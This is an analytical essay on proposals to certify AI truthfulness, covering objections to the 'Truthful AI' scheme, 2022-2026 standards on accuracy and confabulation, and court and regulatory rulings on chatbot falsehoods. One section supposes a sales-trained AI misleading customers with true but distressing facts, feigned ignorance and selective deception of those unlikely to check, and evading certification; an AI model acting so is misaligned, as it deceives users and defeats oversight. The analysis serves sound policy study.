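A system could also escape the rules by pretending to be a person. The European Union was discussing a ban on this in 2021. Even without an enforceable ban, a working certificate would help, because a customer could be as cautious with anyone who lacked one as she is with strangers. When the stakes were high, a person could prove she was human by appearing on live video of a quality too difficult to fake, though this looked safer in 2021 than it does now.

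### The experiments they wanted

Evans and colleagues didn't recommend building all this at once. They were designing rules for companies and people with conflicting interests, some of whom would look for loopholes faster than regulators could respond, and they thought armchair analysis would probably miss something important.

They asked for small trials instead. The first step would be to design a body able to certify or adjudicate. Systems in one narrow field would then have to meet a standard, and the organisers would change whatever worked badly. The trials would show how difficult and how reliable evaluation is, whether anyone wants certified systems, whether standards make people trust AI more, and whether they discourage free discussion.

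### Truthful or merely credible

Readers of the proposal raised several objections, one of which concerns what a certifier can measure. A certifier has no list of all true statements, so it relies on evaluators and on software that predicts their verdicts. It therefore measures how rarely a system says things that these evaluators recognise as likely to be false, which might be better called credibility than truthfulness.

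What evaluators judge true is almost the same as what is true when the subject is the time of the last train. The two differ when evaluators are wrong, and training can widen the gap. Evans and colleagues suggest that developers might train systems on the evaluators' verdicts, which would teach the systems to say whatever scores well. That will usually be the truth, but where evaluators share a misconception, repeating it will score better than correcting it.

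Beliefs that almost everyone holds and badly wants to keep are the hardest case. A company gains little by defending a correct answer that its customers hate, and a certifier that backs the company will lose support too. People expect AI systems to be consistent, so a system that has to affirm one popular falsehood may also have to get related facts wrong.

Evans and colleagues accept that every method of deciding what is true makes errors, and they want rulings to rest on evidence instead of precedent. Because they allow caveats, a system could also openly contradict its evaluators.

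That is a reasonable way to keep true but unpopular claims in circulation, but it doesn't give the certifier any better access to the truth, so the objection still limits what a certificate can promise. A certificate could accurately state that a system "rarely says things that our evaluators can recognise as false", and it would still be worth having. A certifier can't know enough to call a system "truthful". The shorter word will sell better, though, which is a reason to expect certifiers and companies to use it.

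### Misleading people without lying

A more damaging objection is that the standard might make manipulation worse. Suppose the software company trains the hat seller to increase sales, and the certifier forbids explicit falsehoods. The training still rewards sales, so the system learns other ways to get them. Without breaking the certifier's rule, it might describe a child's sunburn in distressing detail, quote the UVB figure and change the subject, or tell a story, clearly labelled as fiction, in which a hat saves somebody's life.

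The certificate has made customers more trusting, so they notice fewer of the remaining tricks, which are the ones the system now uses most. Without the standard, the system might have told crude lies, and customers who caught them would have learned to be careful.

This shows that a standard could do harm, but not that harm is likely. If subtle methods worked better than lies, the system would already be using them and the standard would change little. The harm occurs only if lying is convenient for the system but customers often notice it, and if subtler methods work nearly as well without customers noticing. A trial of the kind Evans and colleagues wanted could test for this by comparing what customers believe after talking to certified and uncertified sellers.

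*Truthful AI* acknowledges that people who trust AI more will sometimes suffer a large loss from a falsehood that slips through, but it predicts that total harm will fall and recommends extra checks when the stakes are high. That is a fair answer about the falsehoods that remain. It helps much less with misleading truths, because a customer has to suspect a problem before she checks for one.

Catching a lie therefore depends mostly on follow-up questions, which many customers will never ask. A system with enough information about its customers might predict which ones won't ask, and mislead only them. If penalties are high, though, even a small chance of somebody catching the system in a lie may deter the company. The certifier can also ask follow-up questions itself, thousands of times, before the system is released.

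Two loopholes seem harder to close. First, a health assistant, a review site and the hat seller could each tell a customer something true, and she could combine these statements into a false conclusion that no single system had stated. Second, Evans and colleagues say that a less confident statement is always less likely to count as negligent, but people also draw conclusions from a lack of confidence. Suppose the hat seller has answered every question about fabrics, then says it has no idea whether a rival's hat blocks UVA. The customer will probably conclude that the hat doesn't. If the system does know, it has lied about itself, and evaluators find that kind of lie hardest to prove.

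In discussing privacy, Evans and colleagues suggest that a system which refuses to discuss certain matters should do so consistently, so that nobody can learn anything from a refusal. A certifier could test for this consistency by asking the same questions about the shop's hats and its rivals' hats and comparing how often the system claims not to know.

The strength of the objection depends on what the system is for. A library's reference assistant has nothing to sell, so banning its falsehoods is unlikely to push it into subtler deception, although readers may still trust it too much. The objection is strong for systems trained to sell things or win votes, and these are the systems whose lies worry Evans and colleagues most. A standard that covers only their statements is probably not enough, and the certifier would also have to examine what their training rewarded. One commenter on an online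 summary by Evans and colleagues wanted to go further and ban or regulate any AI system optimised to persuade people, especially about politics.

### Penalties that ignore harm

The proposed sanctions depend on how false a statement is, not on how much damage it does. A company would pay the same for a careless falsehood about a hat's colour as for an equally blatant one that won a contract worth millions. A fine large enough to deter the second would ruin small shops.

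How false a statement is doesn't predict harm very well. If a hat blocks 60 per cent of ultraviolet light, claiming that it blocks 95 per cent would lead to more sunburn than claiming that it blocks 400 per cent, because people would believe the first figure and nobody would believe the second.

Evans and colleagues accept that later standards might take harm into account. In the meantime, fraud law would apply to a company that used a system to cheat someone out of millions, and losing a certificate does more damage to a company with more business to lose. The objection is convincing against a scheme that relies only on fines, but they never proposed one.

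### Who would control the adjudicator

Evans and colleagues worry at length about political capture. A government might appoint sympathetic judges to the adjudicator, and their rulings could outlast that government by becoming precedents or being used to train the software that makes later rulings. Evans and colleagues suggest watching for rules that forbid an AI system to express an opinion even when it carefully qualifies that opinion.

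Having several evaluation bodies makes it harder for one group to decide what is true, but more likely that someone captures at least one of them. A decentralised body might be harder to capture because its members are scattered and difficult to identify.

Critics think this treats capture as an accident that might happen to a sound institution. They expect governments and companies to compete for control from the beginning, because deciding what AI systems may say is valuable to them. With several standards, developers can pick one that suits them and users can pick one that agrees with them, and neither choice depends much on accuracy. In the same online discussion of the work by Evans and colleagues, one reader feared that this would divide the internet into separate regimes of censorship and propaganda, but thought several such regimes would be better than one. The discussion also included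 a suggestion that people should choose whether to opt in and which of several competing evaluators to use.

Allowing any opinion that carries a caveat doesn't keep the adjudicator out of politics either. A reader on another forum pointed out in response to Evans and colleagues that people often disagree about whether a question is controversial. Somebody has to decide which claims need the caveat, and people would have reason to try to control that decision too.

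The best protection against capture may be to certify claims on fewer subjects. Evans and colleagues mention the possibility of a strict, "impartial" standard for systems that mostly avoid controversial subjects, and a weaker one for systems that discuss them with caveats. They also note that many of the benefits come from subjects on which there is little dispute. A body that certified only claims about subjects like train times and sun hats would still face commercial pressure, but a political party would have little reason to want control of it.

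## 2022 to 2026: what technical standards say about accuracy and confabulation

Evans and colleagues suggested that an existing standards body could also take on truthfulness. Standards bodies have since written a great deal about AI. By July 2026, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. The committee's European counterpart had published 18 and was working on 35.

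Several of these documents define correctness, describe ways to measure it or require companies to manage the risk of errors. None of those described here appears to limit how many false statements a system may make.

### Certifying the company

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard, in December 2023. According to the transatlantic think tank CEPA, it requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, evaluate risks, record their decisions, track performance and act when something goes wrong. The developer of the hat-selling system could meet these requirements by listing false claims about sun protection as a risk, putting a manager in charge of complaints and recording how often the claims occur. The requirements CEPA lists do not include a limit on false claims.

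AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. CEPA points out that OpenAI's does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT. Because so many competitors hold the certificate, it can't help a buyer identify the most accurate one.

Companies could get ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before any international standard existed for the auditors who issue them. The UK's national standards body, BSI (2025), had already certified businesses including KPMG Australia when the rules for certifiers came out in July 2025. BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked auditors, reporting that hundreds of UK firms were offering AI assurance and that AI developers provided many of these services. BSI has a commercial interest because it sells both the standards and the audits. In January 2026 it became the first certifier that the UK's accreditation service had accredited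 for ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets the rules for certifiers. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. During an audit it can point out room for improvement but can't recommend a particular solution. Auditors must have technical knowledge of AI, and an annex governs how much time they spend on an audit. The certifier keeps checking the company after issuing the certificate.

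A truthfulness certifier would need similar rules, because a firm that helped to train the hat seller and then tested it would be judging its own work.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. According to a note, this covers breaches of a company's organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability. A customer who got sunburned after trusting a certified company's chatbot probably couldn't rely on this insurance.

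The same document describes how a scheme for certifying AI products can accept a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence, which avoids checking the same things twice. A truthfulness certifier could test the answers itself and use the management audit to learn whether the company records changes to its system. This would help with companies that certify one version and run another, a problem for which Evans and colleagues had no general solution. It would mostly catch carelessness, though, because a company that swapped versions deliberately could leave the swap out of its records.

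### Defining a correct result

Certifying the answers themselves requires a definition of a correct answer. ISO/IEC 25059, first published in June 2023, provides one for AI systems in general. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, adopted it without changes as the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024). A second edition is in preparation, and voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026.

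The draft, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), defines functional correctness as the degree to which a system provides correct results "with the needed degree of precision". The committee took this definition from a standard for ordinary software and added a note saying that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". The first edition includes the same warning, and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a guide for software architects, gives it as the reason for adapting the definition. A language model that gets one train time in fifty wrong may be working as well as its developers expected, though a calculator with that error rate would be broken.

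ISO/IEC 25059 gives developers and buyers a shared vocabulary and a list of characteristics, so that they can check whether their requirements have left something out. A railway that ordered a chatbot could use the list to notice that its contract covered response times but not correct departure times. The railway would still have to choose the acceptable error rate itself, because the standard doesn't set one and the correctness a system needs depends on its use. ISO/IEC (2024) also issued guidance on evaluating AI systems with a quality model of this kind, which covers correctness, completeness, speed and the use of computing resources.

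Functional correctness differs from truthfulness. A chatbot that answers "I don't know" has stated nothing false but hasn't provided a correct result, so abstaining would presumably lower its correctness but not its truthfulness. The definition also has no exception for errors that no system could have avoided, whereas the standard against negligent falsehoods does.

In the draft, robustness means the degree to which a system maintains its level of functional correctness under any circumstances, whatever that level is. By this definition, a chatbot that gave wrong answers to 30 per cent of questions in every language and on every subject would be very robust. A customer could therefore learn little from a robustness certificate alone about whether to believe the chatbot.

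The committee's basic vocabulary, which dates from 2022, is also changing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a draft amendment on generative AI, adds definitions of terms such as "prompt", "token" and "large language model", but not of "hallucination". It does use the word, stating that retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents before it answers, helps to mitigate hallucinations. If the final version leaves the term undefined, certifiers who test for hallucination will each have to define it themselves.

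### Measuring errors in text

ISO/IEC 4213, one of two drafts in the ISO/IEC programme that deal with measurement, will specify how to measure the performance of models for classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, according to AI Standards Hub, a British website that tracks AI standards. These are tasks such as sorting emails, predicting prices and suggesting films, so the draft doesn't cover free conversation. It could still be useful to a truthfulness certifier, because software that marks a chatbot's answers as true or false is a classifier, and the certifier has to know how often it is wrong.

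The other draft, ISO/IEC 23282, covers systems that process human language. DIN, the German standards body, published it for comment on 4 September 2026 as *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems*. It sets requirements for calculating each measure and for the test data and computing resources. The measures include accuracy, several scores based on overlapping words, scores from other models trained to give them, and human ratings. Separate parts cover tasks such as answering questions, summarising and translating.

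One of those tasks is extracting claims and facts from text, which was the evaluators' first step in the hat example. The draft also has a chapter on systems built from several components. This is relevant to products that combine a search engine with a language model, because a false answer may come from either one.

The choice of measure matters a lot, as one of the word-overlap scores, ROUGE-1, shows. In one common version, it is the share of words in a reference answer that also appear in the system's answer. Suppose that the reference answer is "The last train leaves at 23:10", which has six words if the time counts as one. These replies are invented:

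| Reply | Words shared with the reference | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The last train leaves at 23:40" | 5 of 6 | 83 per cent | No |
| "Your final chance is 23:10" | 1 of 6 | 17 per cent | Yes |

The false reply gets the higher score because it copies the wording and changes only the part that matters to the traveller. Ratings by people would avoid this problem, but they are slow and expensive. A developer free to choose any measure in the draft could pick one that makes its system look better than it is, so a truthfulness standard that relied on ISO/IEC 23282 would have to name the measure for each task.

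None of the draft's headings refers to hallucination or a pass mark. Once the final version is out, a laboratory could state that it had measured a chatbot's accuracy by an agreed method, and other laboratories could repeat the measurement. Someone would still have to decide whether the result was good enough.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. ISO and IEC are preparing guidance on the risks of generative AI systems and on measuring the quality of their output. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications* (2024) proposed the work on output quality in a ballot that opened in November 2024. A further proposal, ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025), would define testing methods and performance criteria for language models. The committee is also writing ISO/IEC 42007, on how to design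 certification schemes for AI systems themselves, which may matter more for truthfulness than any new measure of accuracy.

### Singapore's testing methods

Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that the proposal builds on work by the country's media and communications authority, including its AI Verify Toolkit and a Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models.

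In red teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. According to the description published by BSI, the proposal covers only attacks through prompts, meaning what a tester types into the system, and not attacks such as poisoning the training data. The description presents red teaming and benchmarking as complementary, and the proposal is meant to connect them with the language measures in ISO/IEC 23282.

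The certifier in *Truthful AI* would need both, since measuring typical conversations is close to benchmarking and searching for the worst falsehoods is red teaming. Agreed methods matter especially for the search, because the results depend on how hard the testers try. If one certifier spends a day attacking the hat seller and another spends a month, the second will probably find more falsehoods, so a clean report from the first is weaker evidence than it seems. A standard could at least require certifiers to report how much effort they put in.

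### NIST's definition of confabulation

NIST took a different approach from the software-quality standards by describing false output as a risk. In July 2024 it published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion to its general framework that covers generative AI and is usually called the Generative AI Profile. The profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation, which NIST defines as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts the system's earlier output in the same conversation.

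Some commenters on the profile objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. The same objection could apply to "confabulation", a term psychologists use for false memories that a person believes.

A certifier using NIST's definition of confabulation would count different answers from one using the definition of truthfulness. If the railway's chatbot answers flatly that the last train leaves at 23:40 when it leaves at 23:10, the answer is both a falsehood and a confabulation. If it answers that the train probably leaves at 23:40 but that the traveller should check, the time is still wrong, but the answer may not be a confabulation because it isn't stated confidently. A true answer can also be a confabulation. If the railway has given the chatbot a timetable showing 23:10 but has just moved the train to 23:40, an answer of 23:40 is true but departs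 from the input.

The profile attributes confabulation to the way generative models work, which is to produce statistically likely text that may or may not be accurate. NIST expects the problem to be particularly relevant for open-ended questions that need long answers, and for subjects that need expertise or detailed knowledge of the context. A certifier that asked only short general-knowledge questions would therefore not test the conditions that concern NIST most.

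NIST gives the example of a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI summary of the patient's records contains false information. It also warns that systems may invent reasoning or citations to support an answer, which can make people trust the answer more than they should. Follow-up questions are therefore a less reliable check. A customer who asks the hat seller for its evidence may be reassured by a laboratory report that doesn't exist, unless she tries to find it.

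The profile suggests actions organisations can take against these risks. Most of these actions concern governance, records of where content came from, testing before release, and incident reporting. Organisations use the profile voluntarily and adapt it to their own goals, resources and risk tolerance. CEPA notes that NIST's framework has no official certification comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001.

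In 2024, NIST called the science of measuring AI and its safety generally immature and found the overall harm from confabulation difficult to estimate. Both are good reasons for a standards body not to publish a maximum rate of false answers.

### The European accuracy standard

European standards could have more legal force. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and their providers to declare that level in the instructions for use. The law gives no figure, so much depends on the standards that explain how to comply.

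The European Commission asked CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, to write standards in several areas, including "accuracy specifications". Publication alone doesn't give a standard legal force. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether the standard matches the requirements of the AI Act and, if it does, submits a reference to the standard for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that companies following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

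The accuracy standard has been slow to take shape. An earlier project listing in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that in May 2025 the committee planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in the second part of a framework on trustworthy AI. By 2026 that part was about transparency, although DIN still listed it under the old title. In July 2026 the framework had parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the Luxembourg data sheet listed none on accuracy. Accuracy became a separate project, prEN 18229-4, on 4 August 2026, and DIN listed no draft for it. DIN gives the same starting date for a separate part on robustness.

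StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by a project that supports European experts in standards work, describes the planned content as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for any sector. A standard that broad is unlikely to set a single numerical limit on errors, since an error rate that is acceptable in sorting job applications might be intolerable in helping to control a power grid. The standard could instead require providers to choose suitable measures, justify the level they aim for and publish their results. That would be useful to certifiers, but providers would still largely decide how much error is acceptable.

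Accuracy in this sense is also broader than truthfulness. A camera system that mistakes one face for another is inaccurate, but it hasn't stated a falsehood as a chatbot can. The committee is working on a separate standard for evaluating computer vision and is adopting ISO/IEC 23282 for language. The accuracy article also applies only to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, so it would not cover the hat seller.

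The deadline for these duties has moved. CEPA reports that the EU postponed some of the most demanding obligations for high-risk systems, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is about 16 months after the accuracy project began. About 31 months passed between the start of the ISO/IEC 23282 project, which DIN dates to February 2024, and the publication of the German draft. The schedule is tight, though the committee may be able to reuse work from the earlier plan for accuracy and robustness.

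CEN and CENELEC (2025) shortened their procedure to save time. A draft standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. Under their temporary rule, a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If the accuracy standard takes this route, companies might start relying on it before the committee acts on any objection that its requirements are too weak.

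EN 18286, the first European standard written to help companies comply with the Act, came out in July 2026. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. CEPA notes that it overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but is tied to specific legal duties. According to CEN's listing for *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the standard did not yet carry a presumption of conformity. In Europe, as at ISO, the standard for managing the company was ready before the standard for the system's accuracy.

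### The documents compared

Companies that want a certificate based partly on hallucination tests have had to turn to private schemes such as AIUC-1. The official documents compare as follows:

| Document | Treatment of false output | Threshold | Certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Companies must manage AI risks, which can include false answers | None for false answers | Yes, for the company's management system |
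| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | None directly; it governs the bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 | None for false answers | Accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against it |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023, second edition in draft) | Defines functional correctness and warns that AI systems don't always provide it | None; users decide what they need | Not by itself, since it supplies terms for other assessments |
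| ISO/IEC 4213 (draft) | Measures errors in classification, prediction, clustering and recommendation | None in its stated scope | Not yet |
| ISO/IEC 23282 (draft, 2026) | Sets out ways to score language systems, including on answers to questions | None in its headings | Not yet |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 (proposed) | Would standardise benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI | None in the published description | Not yet |
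| NIST Generative AI Profile (2024) | Defines confabulation and suggests ways to manage it | None | No |
| EN 18286 (2026) | Providers of high-risk systems must organise and document quality controls | None apparent | Would bring a presumption of conformity once the Commission recognises it |
| prEN 18229-4 (begun August 2026) | Will contain requirements and guidance on accuracy | Not yet known | Not yet |

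## 2023 to 2026: who has ruled on alleged AI falsehoods after release

Evans and colleagues proposed an adjudicator that would rule on AI statements that people challenged. No such body existed in 2023, when chatbots with large audiences began to state damaging falsehoods about real people. Some of those people sued, and others complained to data-protection authorities or to the developer.

### Defamation suits in the United States

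In May 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, ChatGPT then invented a complaint with the wrong case number and presented it as the full text of the real one.

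Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia that June, and the court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out the court's three reasons with extracts from the order. First, a reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT makes things up and had seen the warnings, would not have taken the answer as fact. Second, Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Third, he conceded that the answer had done him no harm.

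None of these reasons concerns whether the statement was true, so the ruling is little evidence of ChatGPT's truthfulness. The standard against negligent falsehoods might have produced a different result, because the lawsuit was too recent for ChatGPT to have information about it and its answer could have stated that. Under the comparison test, though, OpenAI would still have won if most chatbots of 2023 would have invented an answer too. The Georgia court's negligence test has a similar weakness. The court asked what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, but according to an objection on Goldman's blog, OpenAI is big enough to set that standard for itself.

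A later case shows how much depends on who holds the records. Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its AI products had falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google does not contend that the statements are true, but the parties disagree about whether anyone else received them. Starbuck's main evidence comes from Google's AI, which allegedly told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could hardly call the AI unreliable and then rely on it for this number.

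In July 2026 the judge let Starbuck's case against Google proceed, because at that stage the claim only had to be conceivable. *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that she also declined to consider Google's accuracy warnings, since nobody had shown her which users saw which warning. The adjudicator in the 2021 design, with every statement on record, could have looked up both answers. The dispute was still unresolved in September, when *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discussed Starbuck's theory of how to prove Google was at fault.

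Some statements are harder to judge true or false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (June 2026) counted Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X as the eighth and ninth of this kind in the United States. The US securities regulator had accused him of fraud. A court found that he had sold crypto tokens without registering them, but he settled the fraud allegations without admitting them. The companies' AI systems allegedly said that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud. That statement distorts a real case rather than inventing one, and an adjudicator would probably see many complaints like this. The accuracy scores in the 2021 design fit such statements better than a verdict of true or false.

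### When the user is the victim

Only the person a falsehood is about can sue for defamation. Riehl, who received the false answer, could not, and neither could a traveller who missed her train because a chatbot gave her the wrong time.

Someone misled by an AI system might have a claim for careless misinformation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline chatbot told a man travelling after his grandmother's death that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip, and he kept a screenshot of the answer. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

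This is close to the complaint about the sun hat, in that a user complains, the evidence is a record of the conversation, and the tribunal asks whether the company could have done better. But the decision came about 15 months after the conversation, and the order only compensated one passenger and did not require the airline to correct the chatbot.

### Eight claims about a Munich publisher

Munich Regional Court I (2026) came closer to the 2021 procedure for judging a statement. Two related publishers objected to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. In January 2026 someone searched for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview affirmed that the shop was known for dubious practices. That overview and a second version a few days later included claims that the shop used subscription traps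 and charged for phone calls that never took place.

The court split the text into separate claims. For each one it considered how an unbiased reader would understand it, whether it was fact or opinion, and who had to prove it. Google had to prove the factual claims that could seriously damage the business. It offered customer reviews, but the court held that reviews by unknown people don't prove the claims in them. The publishers produced a sworn statement that they had no connection with the dubious firms named in the overview. The article that Google gave as its first source didn't mention the publishers.

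The parent company had objected to ten claims and won on eight. The court allowed the claim that the company worked with a debt-collection firm, without finding it true. The claim was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the sworn statement didn't cover it. An adjudicator would also need rules on proof and evidence, which would determine the outcome of many of its cases.

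The court also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw from the overview but the overview did not state. Evans and colleagues drew a similar line when they limited their standard to what a system says.

Under German law, a court can order someone to stop making a claim without finding negligence. The judges still considered what Google could have done, and concluded that it could have compared the overview with its source pages. This is close to asking whether an AI system could feasibly have recognised the falsehood. They rejected the argument that users know they should check, because the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable and they saw little use in a summary that everyone had to verify. The Georgia court had given OpenAI's general warnings much more weight. Under the 2021 design, a notice below the text box would presumably count for little, because what matters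 is how confident a particular statement sounds.

The court used a fast procedure for interim injunctions and issued its order less than four months after the publishers' first complaint. By then, the overview had already changed to include a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious firm. The court ruled anyway, because Google hadn't made a binding promise and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. Anyone ruling on generative systems will often find that the disputed text has disappeared but the system might still produce it.

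Each breach of the injunction could cost Google up to €250,000. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* (2026) lists the injunction as in force from 28 May 2026. The injunction covers only the listed claims about these two companies, so it doesn't require Google to check what its overviews say about any other shop. Google may do so anyway, since other businesses can use the same arguments.

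### Accuracy complaints to data-protection authorities

Europeans have another route, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Fortune (2025) reports that when Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it told him that a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons and sentenced him to 21 years in prison. The story was false, though according to Dawn it included real details of his life.

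This route avoids much of what defeated Walters. Holmen doesn't have to show that anyone believed the story or that it harmed him, and complaining is free. The authority would only need to compare the statement with the facts, which is easy for a murder conviction. But the rule protects only people, and only against errors about themselves, so it doesn't help someone who receives a wrong train time. The Munich court noted that the publishers couldn't rely on it because they were companies.

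noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further so that it stops producing such stories. Deletion does little by itself when a system writes a new answer each time. Fine-tuning would go further than the Munich order because it changes the system, although training a model not to repeat one story may not stop it from inventing others.

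OpenAI had already made a more general change. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* reports noyb's account that ChatGPT stopped producing the story after an update because it now searches the internet when users ask about a person. This probably helped many people who had never complained. It is not a complete solution, because Google's overviews also drew on search results and still confused the publishers with unrelated firms.

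The authorities can be slow to rule. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025) reported that Poland's authority still had not decided a complaint about ChatGPT 18 months after it began investigating in September 2023.

### Crowds, fact-checkers and complaint forms

Evans and colleagues thought that a large open group could judge statements. The best-known attempt at this on social media is Community Notes, on X. Volunteers write corrections to posts, and X shows a correction publicly if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which makes the system hard for one political side to control. Professional fact-checkers do similar work with fewer people and longer explanations.

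Both depend on many people seeing the same statement, which rarely happens with a chatbot's answers. Volunteers can correct a posted screenshot, but the correction reaches people who see the post, not those who get the same falsehood from the chatbot. Neither group can make a developer change anything.

Developers' own complaint channels don't have this problem, because the developer can look up the answer and change the system. According to the Munich judgment, the publishers' lawyers complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, but on 10 February the overview was much the same, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court found that Google had not compared the overview with its sources even after these complaints. Google was also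 judging its own product, and anyone who disagreed with its decision would have had to go to court.

### Proposals for something purpose-built

Each of these routes works best when a falsehood harms an identifiable person. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry about careless speech, meaning plausible, confident answers with small errors, misleading references or biased information, whose harm to science, education and public debate builds up gradually. They found only limited duties of truthfulness in EU law, mostly for particular sectors. They proposed a legal duty on language model providers to reduce careless speech, with open and democratic processes for bringing the models closer to the truth.

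One of their precedents was a German ruling against Google over its autocomplete suggestions. The Munich court considered the same line of cases in 2026 and decided that an AI overview does much more than suggest a search term, because it answers the question.

The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose would apply to the system, so nobody would have to prove that a particular error had hurt them, but somebody would still have to decide when a company had made too many errors. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to market-surveillance authorities, though the Munich court pointed out that this only adds to other legal remedies. An authority enforcing the proposed duty could treat such complaints as evidence of a pattern without ruling on each one.

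Evans and colleagues suggested a version that needs no new law. A certifier could offer private adjudication to users of the systems it certifies, and companies that broke the standard could face penalties or lose their certificates. The right to complain would come from a contract, and the certifier could extend it to every user, but developers who expected to lose many cases would not sign up.

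They also suggested using a central prediction market to keep rulings up to date. Evaluators could submit disputed questions to the market, with a subsidy to attract informed bets, and reopen a ruling when the market's probability moved a lot. This might work for a forecast or a scientific controversy, but it would not help Holmen, because few people would bet on whether a private citizen had committed a crime and he would not want them to.

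### How many complaints there would be

OpenAI (2026), in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, gives ChatGPT 1.2 billion weekly users. All the other assumptions in this calculation are invented, and chosen to be round:

| Step | Assumption | Result for one week |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 per user | 12 billion |
| Answers with a negligent falsehood | 1 in 100 | 120 million |
| Complaints | 1 for every 1,000 such answers, and no mistaken complaints | 120,000 |
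| Working time | 2 hours per complaint | 240,000 hours |
| Staff | 30 hours of casework each | 8,000 people |

The work would take 80 people if the rate of falsehoods and the share of people who complain were both ten times lower, and 800,000 if both were ten times higher. Two hours is also far less than the Munich court needed, and the estimate covers only one company's chatbot.

The tiers that Evans and colleagues proposed would reduce the work. If software settled 99 per cent of the complaints, people would have to decide 1,200 a week, which would take 800 staff at 20 hours per complaint. But the software would make mistakes. The model that Lin and colleagues trained in 2021 agreed with human markers at most 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, a person would disagree with about 4,750 of the automatic rulings every week. Newer software should do better, and it would pass its least certain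 cases to people, but an error rate of even one in 200 would mean about 600 wrong rulings a week.

Grouping complaints would help more if many of them concerned the same falsehood. One ruling could then settle thousands of complaints, and the developer would have to stop the system from making the claim to anyone. The adjudicator would need software that recognises the same claim in different words. Grouping would do little for falsehoods about private individuals, since hardly anyone else asks about them.

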